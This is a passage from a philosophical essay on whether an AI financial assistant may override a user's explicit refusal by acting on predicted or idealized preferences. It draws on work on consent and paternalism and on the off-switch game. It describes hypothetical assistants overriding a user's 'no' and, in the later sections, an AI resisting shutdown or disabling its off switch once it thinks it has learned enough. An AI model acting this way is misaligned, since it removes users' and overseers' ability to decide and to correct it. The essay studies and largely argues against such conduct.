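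Dworkin's other well-known example fits Nadia's case less well. On Monday, the owner of a painting doesn't know it is valuable and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he finds out. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. But the imaginary seller knows less than the real one, whereas the imaginary Nadia knows more. Someone who favors idealizing could say the forced sale is unfair because it relies on what the owner would have agreed to when he knew less.

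In the reverse case, the owner believes that his painting is a lost masterpiece and refuses $100 for it. An hour with an expert would convince him that it is worth $20, and he would then gladly sell it. Taking the painting and leaving $100 on the table would make the owner richer and delight his better-informed self, but the buyer still can't do it, because the owner hasn't agreed to sell.

Philosophers explain this by describing consent as the exercise of a normative power, an ability to change what other people are permitted or obliged to do. Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* describes someone who asks to borrow a car to catch a flight. By agreeing, the owner releases the borrower from a duty not to take the car. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) explains that powers like this have their normal effect only when someone exercises them. Just as a runner who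 would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal, a judge who would have signed a warrant has not authorized a search.

Nadia used a power of this kind when she let the assistant move her savings, and again when she limited that permission by telling it to go by what she says now. The Nadia who has finished a month of study exists only in the assistant's model, so she can't remove that limit.

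Hypothetical consent can still matter. Dworkin accepts that a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding should consider whether he would agree to a transfusion. Enoch considers the objection that, even here, the patient's reason for agreeing, such as her wish to live, justifies the transfusion, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. He replies that she might have agreed for many other reasons, from obedience to doctors to wanting to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, because it can be enough that she would have agreed.

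That seems right, but the argument is about people who cannot answer. Dworkin says the unconscious man in his example loses nothing by not being consulted, because he would have consented at that time and in those circumstances. The assistant did consult Nadia, in her actual circumstances, and she refused. Enoch does not think hypothetical consent can replace actual consent when sovereignty, or having the last say, is at stake.

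### The colleague's book

People can also object to a correct prediction. Enoch reports an example from Japa Pallikkathayil in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking.

If you take the book without asking, his resentment seems reasonable, even if you correctly predicted that he would lend it and he doesn't need it that week. The book was his to lend, and you answered for him. Asking would have left the decision with him, though you would have ended up with the book either way.

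Nadia could make the same complaint. Suppose the assistant buys the fund, and a year later she has read everything on its list and agrees that the fund was the better investment. She can consistently say that the assistant was correct about shares but had no right to buy them. Her complaint is stronger than the colleague's because she had explicitly refused, while he had said nothing.

Someone who favors idealizing can try to include the resentment in the prediction. Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would recommend that others do to the colleague as he actually is. An adviser who knew how much the colleague would mind would tell you to wait until he got back. This gives the right answer about the book, and a similar question might protect Nadia. But it turns the colleague's objection into one more fact for the adviser to consider. If the adviser thought the colleague would soon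 get over it and that you needed the book badly, you could take it. The colleague would probably think that this still missed the point.

### Weighing a refusal and obeying it

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, gives the clearest account of what it misses. He describes two patients who need a feeding tube and refuse the operation. Bob has had a stroke but understands the risks and benefits, and he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't fully understand the risks and benefits, and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor. Carl has never had the capacity to make this decision, so someone else must make it for him.

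Suppose that both men go without the operation because they don't want it. Carl's surrogate has considered what would be good for him. Perhaps forcing surgery on him would do more harm than the tube would do good, or getting his own way is part of a good life for Carl. His wishes are one consideration among several, and here they outweigh the others. Groll calls a will that counts in this way "substantially decisive".

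Bob's will should be "structurally decisive". His refusal excludes the medical benefits from the doctor's decision, so it doesn't have to outweigh them. She can still try to persuade him, but if she fails, she can't set his refusal aside by showing that the surgery would be good for him.

Groll then imagines that Bob's doctor treats him as the surrogate treats Carl. The doctor considers everything, including his wishes, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he asked for because he asked for it. He might still reply that it wasn't her decision to make, and Groll thinks he would be right. The doctor has disrespected Bob's will even while doing what he wants.

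An assistant could treat Nadia in the same way. Suppose it gives 50 points to respecting her wish and 40 points to the expected benefit of the index fund, so it leaves her money in cash. In March it becomes more optimistic about shares, the benefit rises to 60 points, and it buys the fund, although Nadia has said nothing new. Giving her wish 500 points would make this less likely, but a good enough forecast would still outweigh it. If the assistant treated her refusal as structurally decisive, a better forecast might be a reason to message her but could never justify moving the money.

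None of this requires Nadia to know anything about investing. Groll points out that authority over what to do works differently from authority over what is true. If I know that a claim is false, your saying it gives me no reason to believe it. But if a matter is yours to decide, I can have reason to follow your instruction even when I know it will do no good. The assistant can therefore respect Nadia's refusal while still believing, and saying, that she is making a mistake.

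One explanation of Nadia's authority is that competent adults have a right to decide matters that concern their own good. Groll thinks this explains Bob's case well but doubts that it explains every case. He imagines two employers, Eleanor and Zella. Eleanor bans trans fats from the company cafeteria for her employees' good, although they all oppose the ban. Zella introduces the same ban because her employees ask for it and persuade her that it would be good for them, though she doesn't think she needs their permission. Neither treats her employees' wishes as an order, but only Eleanor seems to do anything wrong. Groll suggests this is because she acts partly on the belief that her employees can judge well but are failing to.

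If the assistant bought the fund because it expected Nadia to judge badly, it would be in Eleanor's position. It may be strange to criticize software for its attitudes, but the objection doesn't have to depend on them. Van Oosterum groups Groll and Enoch as defenders of an "exclusionary strategy", and distinguishes versions about motives from versions about justification. On a version about justification, neither the assistant nor the company that built it could use Nadia's own good to justify moving her money, whether or not the assistant has motives.

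The argument still has a gap. Sometimes the person who wants to intervene is right that someone is about to make a bad choice, and Groll asks why that isn't enough to justify intervening. He calls this a hard question, says the answer would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy, and doesn't try to answer it there. He has also defended the view that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely for their own good. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) replies that he has misidentified the right. So the second position depends heavily on people's reactions to cases like Bob's and the colleague's. Those reactions are strong and widely shared, but the argument is less likely to persuade someone who doesn't share them.

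### The unsafe bridge

The most familiar counterexample comes from John Stuart Mill, and Enoch uses a modified version. You are about to step onto a bridge, unaware that it is unstable. I know it is, but we don't share a language and the interpreter hasn't arrived, so I hold you back. You object, but I keep holding you. This seems permissible, and a natural explanation is that you would agree if you knew about the bridge. If so, your idealized preference outweighs your actual refusal in this case.

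A defender of the second position can reply that stopping you to inform you is different from overruling you once you know the danger. If the interpreter arrives and explains it, and you say you understand and want to cross anyway, I have to let go. I have delayed your decision by a few minutes and helped you make it, whereas carrying you home would have meant making it for you.

An assistant could do something similar. If Nadia was on a plane when it discovered that a payment she had ordered was going to a fraudster, it could hold the payment until she landed. She told it to go by what she says, but she hasn't yet said what to do if a payment is going to a fraudster.

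She has said what to do about the index fund, so the assistant can't defend buying it in this way. In this respect she is like Fatima, an example in Groll's *Paternalism and Rights* (2018). Fatima loves loud, live music, and her doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year if she doesn't wear earplugs. She has ignored them and wants to go to a concert tonight. A friend who hid her car keys could hardly claim to be giving her time to find out about the risk.

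This reply works only if there is a point at which someone has been informed enough. If the assistant could keep control of Nadia's money until she had learned everything a month of study would teach her, I could keep hold of your arm until you had finished a course in bridge engineering. It should be enough to tell you, in words you understand, that the bridge may collapse, even if you still disagree with me about whether to cross it.

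The case is harder if you announced beforehand that nobody should ever grab you, even to warn you of danger. On a strict version of the second position, I would have to let you walk onto the bridge. I suspect most people would grab you anyway, and it is hard to blame them, since the delay would take a few minutes and the fall could kill you. A defender may therefore have to make an exception for brief interruptions in emergencies, even against an explicit refusal. That exception would not cover Nadia's savings, because holding cash for another month is not an emergency and she can change her mind whenever she likes.

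### Where the view runs out

A person's refusal is decisive only about what is theirs to decide. If half the money in Nadia's account belongs to her brother, she can't settle what happens to his half. Berlin made the general point in a 1962 television interview that if one person has too much freedom, others lose theirs, and he considered this a perfectly adequate reason to limit that person's freedom.

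It is harder to say where a person's own sphere ends. Berlin says in the lecture that the line between private life and public authority is "a matter of argument, indeed of haggling". If Nadia's savings lose value, her brother may have to support her when she is old. But if effects like that were enough to give other people a say, she could decide almost nothing for herself. Berlin also doesn't fully support the view that refusals are decisive. In the interview, he gives another adequate reason for controlling people, which is that they need goods such as security and peace whether they want them or not. Someone who holds the view can't accept that as a general reason for overriding people for their own benefit.

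Being able to refuse decisively also doesn't entitle someone to whatever they ask for. Groll notes that Bob can refuse surgery but can't necessarily demand it, because a doctor may have reasons not to operate that have nothing to do with Bob's good. Nadia can likewise stop the assistant from buying shares, but she can't make it help her hide money from the tax authorities.

The view gives much less guidance about people who haven't expressed any wish. They haven't refused anything, but that doesn't mean others may do what they think best. In another of Groll's examples, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts, though she could have asked him first. It has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, so she isn't acting against his will, but he would be very upset to find out.

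Other predictions seem harmless. Enoch mentions Tom Dougherty's suggestion that you may gently touch a sleeping train passenger at the last stop, since the passenger would presumably agree. You can't ask the passenger first without waking them, and little is at stake. But an assistant can usually ask a new user whether to follow their stated or idealized preferences. It has a better case for relying on predictions when the matter is small or the person can't answer.

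### Norms for an assistant's role

Designers could also give Nadia the last word by changing what they want the assistant to achieve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticizes the idea that an AI is aligned with a person when it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible. People's preferences change, and they conflict across contexts, so it is often unclear which ones the AI should match. The paper proposes that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its social role. A system with a narrow job would follow norms for that job, and a general-purpose assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards.

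On this approach, the designer of Nadia's assistant would ask what a good financial assistant does when a client has heard its advice and rejected it. Plausibly, it makes sure the client has understood and then follows the client's instruction. The assistant wouldn't need to predict what Nadia would think after a month of study, so it wouldn't matter which book she read first. The rule could also make her refusal decisive by specifying that the decision is hers, without assigning points to her wishes.

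However, the protection would come from the norm and not from Nadia. If banks, regulators and most customers agreed that a good assistant moves idle savings into index funds, she would be no better off than before. And if designers only estimate what everyone would agree to, Dworkin can object again that nobody has agreed to anything.

Some later documents take an approach similar to this paper's, though not necessarily because of it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes norms of this kind, such as the one about fixing a bug the user's way. But it is one company's account of a good assistant, not the result of a negotiation among everyone with a stake in it, and it still judges a user's reliance on Claude by an idealized standard. *Constructive Alignment* stays closer to preferences, since its reflective endorsement test depends on them.

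## The view that it depends on what the refusal protects

On the third position, refusals differ in force because they protect different things. Suppose a man dismisses a pop-up because he is late for a train, and a woman refuses because she believes God will judge her by her own choices and not by a machine's guesses. If every actual refusal is decisive, the two refusals have equal force, but many people would say that it is worse to override the woman. Enoch's 2017 paper on hypothetical consent contains most of the ideas the third position needs, although he was writing about patients and citizens, not AI systems. The paper also begins to answer a question that Groll left open, about what is valuable in autonomy.

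### Whether imagined consent does any work

Enoch first has to show that hypothetical consent can matter at all, even for the unconscious patient who needs a transfusion. He sets out the objection that it adds nothing as what he calls the Transitivity Argument:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as wanting to live.
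3. "In virtue of" is transitive. If A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. He compares the argument to one about chemistry. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water. If a biological effect would occur with any of them, the substance's solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does, even though the solubility depends on the structure. Similarly, if a doctor may treat the patient whatever her reasons for agreeing would have been, her hypothetical consent can be what permits the treatment.

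This reply works only where we don't care why the person would agree. Enoch thinks that is plausible for conditions such as "if she were conscious" or "if he were well informed". It is less plausible for "if he were rational", because asking what a rational person would agree to may amount to asking what there is good reason to agree to. So the more an assistant improves its imaginary Nadia, the less her agreement adds to the existing case for index funds.

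The reply also leaves open when hypothetical consent matters. To settle that, Enoch asks why actual consent matters in a given case, and then whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. People look for water because they are thirsty, and hypothetical water doesn't quench thirst. Hypothetical consent might serve the purpose of actual consent, depending on what that purpose is.

### Five patients

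Enoch compares five patients who need a transfusion. Two are Christian Scientists who reject transfusions on religious grounds, and two are afraid of needles. In each pair, one patient is conscious and refuses, while the other is unconscious but would refuse if awake. The fifth patient is unconscious and would happily agree.

| Patient | Answer, actual or predicted | Verdict on giving the transfusion |
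|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | Would agree | Permissible, perhaps required |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Would refuse | Permissible, perhaps required |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse | Unsure, but worse than for the other unconscious patients |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | Refuses | Unsure |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses | Unsure, but worse than for the conscious patient who is afraid of needles |

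On this view, a doctor may treat an unconscious man who is afraid of needles, even though he would refuse if he woke up. Predicting whether a patient would consent can't explain why the doctor may treat him but not an unconscious Christian Scientist, because both would refuse.

The man might agree to the transfusion if he were rational, and we can stipulate that the Christian Scientist would too, because she would give up her faith. Enoch thinks the difference between them would remain. Both might also be glad afterwards, since her religion might forbid her to accept a transfusion without regarding it as bad to have had one. And if both would be upset to find out, Enoch thinks hiding the transfusion from the man would be much less wrong than hiding it from her.

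Enoch's own explanation is that the Christian Scientist's refusal goes deeper. He makes this more precise using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Both patients may want equally strongly to avoid the transfusion, but the Christian Scientist also wants to have that desire and wants it to guide what she does. The man may wish he were rid of his fear and hope that his love of life will win. His refusal conflicts with much of what he cares about, while hers is part of who she takes herself to be, so treating her is an assault on her self in a way that treating him is not. If he loses consciousness, the main problem with treating him disappears because nobody has to hold him down, but the main problem with treating her would remain even if she were unconscious.

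Both a person's deep commitments and their hypothetical consent seem to matter. Enoch considers a devout Christian Scientist who, if awake, would lose his nerve and ask for a blood transfusion. If he is awake and does ask, doctors should clearly give it to him. If he is unconscious, his predicted answer conflicts with his commitment, and Enoch isn't sure what doctors should do. But he thinks the man differs both from a steadfast believer, who would still refuse, and from someone with no objection to transfusions. A system that only predicted people's answers would record that this man would consent, but not that consenting conflicts with his commitment.

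### Sovereignty and nonalienation

The depth of a person's commitment cannot be all that matters, however. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists that it is his body and his life, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy by taking over a decision that was his to make, even though he has no deep commitment about salt.

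Enoch separates two concerns that people call autonomy. Nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last say over a decision, whatever one chooses. The two can conflict. In an example from *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch 2024), he is deeply committed to a diet but is about to give in to a dessert when his son takes it away. This brings his life closer to his commitments but takes the decision out of his hands.

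Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, because we can find out what someone's deep commitments require by asking what they would agree to if their superficial desires were filtered out. But it can never serve sovereignty, because if the salt is Enoch's to decide about and he has decided, it doesn't matter what he would have decided under other conditions. This distinction also helps explain the five patients. Treating a conscious patient against their will violates their sovereignty, whatever their reasons. With unconscious patients, sovereignty no longer applies in the same way, and the remaining question is whether the treatment violates a deep commitment.

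Consent to sex is a good test of the distinction. If someone has said no, the fact that she would have consented under other conditions doesn't make sex permissible, even if she refused because of a desire she doesn't endorse. A theory based only on depth would get this wrong. Enoch's explanation is that sovereignty over sex is very important. He adds that an ideal adviser would very plausibly advise against sex that a person has actually refused, because some of people's deepest commitments about sex concern who has the final say. Some people may feel similarly about their money.

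In another example, which Enoch credits to the philosopher Peter Railton, a composer seems to have made a mistake in a score. An editor who corrects it in her absence may be respecting her sovereignty, because the correction carries out what she was trying to write. So even sovereignty may allow some gentle idealization. But if she is present and insists that it isn't a mistake, the editor can't claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it. The editor can argue with her, and might even change the score out of loyalty to her deeper musical commitments. An assistant that corrects an obvious typing error in one of Nadia's payments is like the editor working alone, while one that buys the index fund is like the editor who changes the score while the composer protests.

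The distinction also matters for CEV. Enoch says that a dictatorship whose policies fit everyone's deep commitments, but which gives them no say, is still a dictatorship. He concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make political authority legitimate. An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated wishes might do very well on nonalienation, which would count in its favour, and still leave people without sovereignty. Yudkowsky seems to recognise this problem, since he hopes that people will eventually replace the arrangement with voting.

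In the 2017 paper, Enoch leaves open whether sovereignty matters in its own right or only because it usually goes with nonalienation. If it matters only for that reason, Nadia's position would be considerably weaker, because an assistant that reliably matched her deep commitments would owe her little more. Enoch discusses the relation between the two values in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022).

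Enoch's work on nudging suggests a reply she could make. He imagines that he keeps kosher but sometimes can't resist bacon, so a cafeteria owner places the bacon away from eye level to help him. He can still take it, and he ends up doing what he is deeply committed to, so the nudge reduces neither his sovereignty nor his nonalienation. But he thinks it still leaves him less than fully autonomous, because he didn't keep kosher through his own control of the choice. He compares this to an archer who shoots well but hits the target by a fluke. The archer's achievement is complete only if she hits the target because of her skill, and a person is fully autonomous only if he lives by his commitments because he had the say.

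If that is right, even a perfectly accurate assistant couldn't give Nadia everything valuable about autonomy by choosing correctly for her, or by nudging her to choose correctly. Suppose it obeys her refusal but preselects the index fund on every screen until she leaves the box ticked. She had the last say, and the fund may suit her deepest aims, but the assistant's design explains the result better than her judgement does. Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and he thinks a nudge that people know about typically damages it less than a hidden one.

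### Three people who press "no"

Suppose an assistant asks its users whether it should go by what they would want after more thought, and three of them press "no". Tom is standing in the rain, trying to pay for parking. Miriam believes that people must answer to God for their own choices, and that letting a prediction of herself choose would evade that responsibility. Nadia simply thinks it's her money and her decision.

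Tom's refusal resembles the fear of needles. He doesn't identify with his irritation, and by the evening he may be embarrassed about it. He may not even have meant to refuse idealization, only to get rid of the message. But the question was his to answer, so the assistant can't treat his "no" as a "yes". It could reasonably ask him again when he is dry. If he later spends a month in hospital, unable to answer, his two seconds of annoyance seem a poor reason not to pay his bills the way he would want.

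Miriam's refusal protects her sovereignty and her deep commitments. Her conviction still counts when she is asleep or in hospital, so the assistant needs some other rule for her bills. This holds whether or not the designer finds her theology convincing. Enoch says that even if reason rejected Christian Science without reservation, there would still be reason to respect the Christian Scientist's autonomy, at least within limits. A philosophical conviction can have the same force, so a user who has read Berlin and resolved never to let anyone speak for her "real" self has as good a claim as Miriam.

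Nadia's refusal is like Enoch's request for the salt. It doesn't have to reflect a deep commitment, so proving that she has no strong feelings about cash wouldn't help the assistant.

So far, this agrees with the view that an actual refusal is decisive. But Enoch claims only that hypothetical consent can't satisfy sovereignty, so something else might still outweigh it. He is unsure, for example, whether doctors may treat the conscious man who is afraid of needles, whose life is at stake. Nadia would lose some investment returns on money she can move whenever she likes, and it is hard to see how that could outweigh her sovereignty.

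### Judging depth without a model

Tom and Miriam may both press the same button within two seconds. To tell their refusals apart, the assistant has to know whether each of them endorses the desire behind the refusal and how that desire fits with what else they care about. *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* states that, on accounts like Frankfurt's, we can determine whether an action is autonomous only by looking at the person's hierarchy of desires. To do that, an assistant would have to build a detailed model of the person, which may be what the person refused.

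How serious this is depends on what the person objects to. Nadia objects only to the assistant acting on its predictions when they contradict what she says, so it can estimate the depth of her refusal without disobeying her. A user who rejects the idea of a better-informed self has a stronger complaint, because picking out the desires she endorses and discarding the rest is already a step towards constructing that self. If a user objects to any modelling at all, the assistant can't weigh her objection without modelling her.

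The model could also be wrong. Suppose again that Nadia's former husband controlled her money. She may regard her dislike of financial advice as an unwelcome leftover from the marriage, much as the anxious patient regards his fear. Or she may think the most important thing the marriage taught her was to run her own affairs, in which case her refusal is more like the Christian Scientist's. Her messages and bank statements could fit either story, and a company that earns fees from index funds would have a reason to prefer the first. Philosophy doesn't settle how to choose between them, either. Enoch likes Frankfurt's approach but says he doesn't want to adopt a specific view of what makes a commitment deep, and an engineer would need one to score refusals for depth.

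Enoch recognizes part of the problem in a footnote, where he says that he isn't doing politics yet, and that perhaps we don't want the state to diagnose citizens' deep commitments or decide which parts of their selves are central. As he says, this doesn't threaten his more abstract claims. But a company that runs an assistant for millions of strangers is more like a state than like a daughter at dinner, because the daughter has known her father all her life and he can reach for the salt himself.

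One reply is that the assistant could ask, "Did you just want this message to go away, or would you object whenever I did this?" This takes a few seconds and requires no profile, and it would probably work well for Tom. But Miriam shouldn't have to explain her theology to a bank's software before it respects her answer. If the assistant wants reasons, people who express themselves easily will get more protection than people who don't. It also has to decide whether to believe what it hears. If it checks Miriam's answer against her past behaviour, it is modelling her again. If it takes her word for how deeply she objects, it is unclear why it wouldn't take her word in the first place. A decent answer is that people can know how much something matters to them without knowing anything about the stock market, but that supports trusting the refusal as well as the explanation.

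The other reply is to presume that every refusal is deep. Then the assistant doesn't have to model or question anyone, but Tom loses help that he would have welcomed. The loss is greater when more is at stake. If a hospital presumed that every objection to needles was deep, it would let the unconscious anxious patient die because of a fear he wished he didn't have. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, makes the related point that leaving people alone isn't always clearly safer than interfering with their choices. Presuming depth also removes most of the practical difference between this position and the view that every refusal is decisive.

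For an everyday assistant, the presumption still looks like the better policy. Tom loses little, because he can change the setting once he is out of the rain. If the assistant mistakes Miriam's conviction for irritation, it may violate her religious beliefs for years without her finding out. The assistant could presume depth and still ask Tom once, at a calmer moment, whether he meant it. This approach wouldn't work for an unconscious patient, because nobody can ask the patient or reverse a death.

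### Refusals with an unjust history

The later paper also casts doubt on depth as a sign of autonomy. Enoch describes a woman who grew up in a society where women go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to live this way, and none of her higher-order desires conflicts with that preference. Judged by her higher-order desires, her preference is as deep as the Christian Scientist's refusal. But Enoch thinks that when oppression has gone this far, the woman is less autonomous, not more.

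Enoch proposes that a preference lacks the value of nonalienation to the extent that an injustice against the person shaped it in the right kind of way. But if a kidnapper locks someone in a room that happens to contain a piano, and she comes to love playing it, that love can still be fully her own. He admits that he has no complete account of which causal histories count.

This gives the assistant a reason to worry about people who accept idealization as well as people who refuse it. A woman whose family taught her that she was unfit to handle money might sincerely tell the assistant to do whatever it thinks best. If a company examines Nadia's refusal for hidden causes, it should examine this woman's agreement too, though the company has much less incentive to do so.

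The proposal could discount Nadia's refusal. If she insists on control because her husband wrongly took it from her, an injustice shaped her preference, and it did so because it was unjust. Discounting her refusal for that reason would be perverse, because she learned to resist the injustice rather than adapt to it. Enoch allows people to make such a preference their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it. That would help Nadia if she has thought about her marriage in this way. But the criterion probably also needs to distinguish preferences that adapt to an injustice from those that resist it.

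Other refusals reflect a poor set of options. Someone might refuse idealization because the only assistant available belongs to a bank that sells index funds. On Enoch's account, choosing the best of several bad options is not an adaptive preference, and the reasons against interfering are no weaker because the options are bad. The assistant should give the refusal full weight, but it shouldn't conclude that the person would also refuse an independent adviser.

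All this makes depth even harder to measure. A system would need to know how someone's desires arose, as well as what they are now, and to judge which people in her life had treated her unjustly. Enoch urges modesty about such judgements and warns that the inquiry needed to make them may itself be morally unacceptable. He also denies that an unjust history is in itself a reason to interfere, and he thinks that failing to take such a person's choice seriously still seems to violate her sovereignty. So on his view, even if the assistant could prove that an injustice lay behind Nadia's refusal, that would not in itself be a reason to override her decision about her own money.

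## Whether a learning system should treat a refusal as evidence or as a limit

Nadia's assistant is a value learner, which means it infers what she wants from her behaviour, words and feedback, and acts on the inference. It needs no special rule for the word "no", because it treats her refusal as one more observation, like a cancelled transfer, and uses it to revise its estimate of what would be good for her. Some researchers hope that such systems will defer to people without being programmed to, because a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to listen when they object.

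### The off-switch game

The main argument for that hope comes from a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an act on behalf of a human, and the act is worth U to her. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, by telling her what it proposes and letting her either approve or switch the robot off.

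Suppose she never makes mistakes, so she approves when U is zero or more and refuses when U is negative. If the robot defers, it gets U whenever the act would help her and 0 whenever the act would harm her. If it acts at once, it gets the same gains but also the losses. If it switches itself off, it avoids the losses but misses the gains. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

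Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for expected value. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could fall on either side of zero. This holds even if the robot is very confident that the act is good.

For this to work, her answer has to depend on U. If lightning hits the switch, the robot learns nothing about what she wants.

People do make mistakes, though, and then deferring has a cost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They also consider an adult who usually chooses well but sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring becomes

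Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how sharply her chance of approving rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to defer when it is unsure and her answers track U closely, and less when it is confident but expects her to overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

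### After Nadia says no

Suppose the assistant thinks buying the index fund is worth +10 to Nadia with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, judged by what she would want after her month of study. Buying at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If Nadia were a perfect judge, deferring to her would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she would stop the purchase only if it were bad.

Now suppose the assistant thinks she gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, whether the purchase is good or bad. She would approve 70% of the good purchases and 30% of the bad ones. Deferring would be worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, which is less than buying at once.

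If the assistant asks anyway, she says no in 34% of cases (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), and the purchase would have been good in 27 of every 34 refusals. Her "no" therefore lowers the probability that the fund is good from 90% to about 79%, and the expected value of buying it from 7 to about 3.8. A pure maximizer updates on her answer as probability theory requires, but still buys the fund because the expected value remains above zero.

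If her "no" were always binding, the assistant would get 5.7 per encounter instead of 7, a loss of 1.3. But the assistant calculates this loss using its own estimate that such purchases are good 90% of the time. If the true rate is 80%, obeying her is worth 4.4 and overriding her only 4. A binding rule therefore partly protects against the assistant's overconfidence.

| Probability that buying is good for her | Buying without asking | Asking a perfect judge and obeying | Asking someone who errs 30% of the time and obeying | Error rate above which the assistant overrides "no" |
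|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 5.7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2% |

Nadia might say no twice. If her two answers were independent, the second would bring the expected value of buying down to about −1.3, and the assistant would stop. But if she was wrong the first time, she would probably be wrong again for the same reason, so a sensible assistant would give the second answer little weight.

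Even a very low error rate can make deferring the worse choice. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant called Rob that is 90% sure Alice would like an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average, while deferring to a perfect Alice is worth 40.5. If Rob estimates more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, booking without asking has the higher expected value. This threshold is much lower than Nadia's because Alice has little to lose from a bad booking.

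Neth also distinguishes deferring to people from learning from them. Under the assumptions of the original game, Rob always has a reason to hear what Alice thinks, since the information is free and might be useful. But Rob can hear her say no and still book the hotel. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, which is nearly impossible. Neth points out that once people can send misleading signals, designers instead have to give the system the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

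### When a refusal has nothing left to teach

As the assistant learns more about Nadia, her case moves to lower rows of the table. At 99% confidence, asking even a perfect judge is worth only 0.2 more than buying at once, and at 100% it would be worth nothing extra. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm this for people with limited judgement, finding that an AI of this kind leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

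The LessWrong article *updated deference* explains that an AI that is unsure of its goal might let people shut it down because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. But it would serve the goal better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has gathered all the evidence it can, their objections give it no further reason to stop. AI theorists call this the problem of fully updated deference. A capable AI can also predict that it will reach this point, so it may resist a shutdown now to finish learning and act later.

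Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's use of the off switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Nadia's assistant has many other sources, including her bank statements and messages.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a short debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Russell said that the objection assumes an AI with complete confidence in a terrible goal, which could only happen if its designers had ruled out the right goal from the start. Even then, if they had left in a goal that was 0.1% different, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, which he thought would probably be far better than they could do unaided. Yudkowsky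 replied that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. He thinks that any learning rule people now know how to state would by then have settled on something far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is over whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people's wishes that they cannot correct.

This dispute matters if the worry is catastrophe, but Nadia has a complaint whoever wins it. Suppose Russell is right and the assistant's model of her gets steadily more accurate. Her refusals then lose their influence because the model is good. Nadia turned down exactly this kind of assistant, one that gives her 99.9% of what she would want on reflection and manages her money far better than she could unaided.

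Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) reach a related result in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. In their example, an AI helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code will work on. If the AI always asks before running the code, the best possible average result is 1. If it asks only about the newer code, which would crash an old system, and runs the older code without asking, the average is 1.75. So even an AI that serves a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking.

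Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions without any loss. An idealized Nadia knows everything the actual Nadia knows and more, so an assistant with a good enough model of her would never need to ask. Keeping the assistant ignorant doesn't reliably solve this, because giving the AI less information, or the human more, sometimes makes the AI defer less.

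### Rejecting the use of the estimate

Nadia's "no" to the index fund is an ordinary refusal, and a system can reasonably treat it as evidence that the fund may be wrong for her. Her instruction to go by what she says now is harder to treat as evidence. She could agree that buying the fund has an expected value of 7 for her and still refuse, because she rejects using the estimate to decide the purchase.

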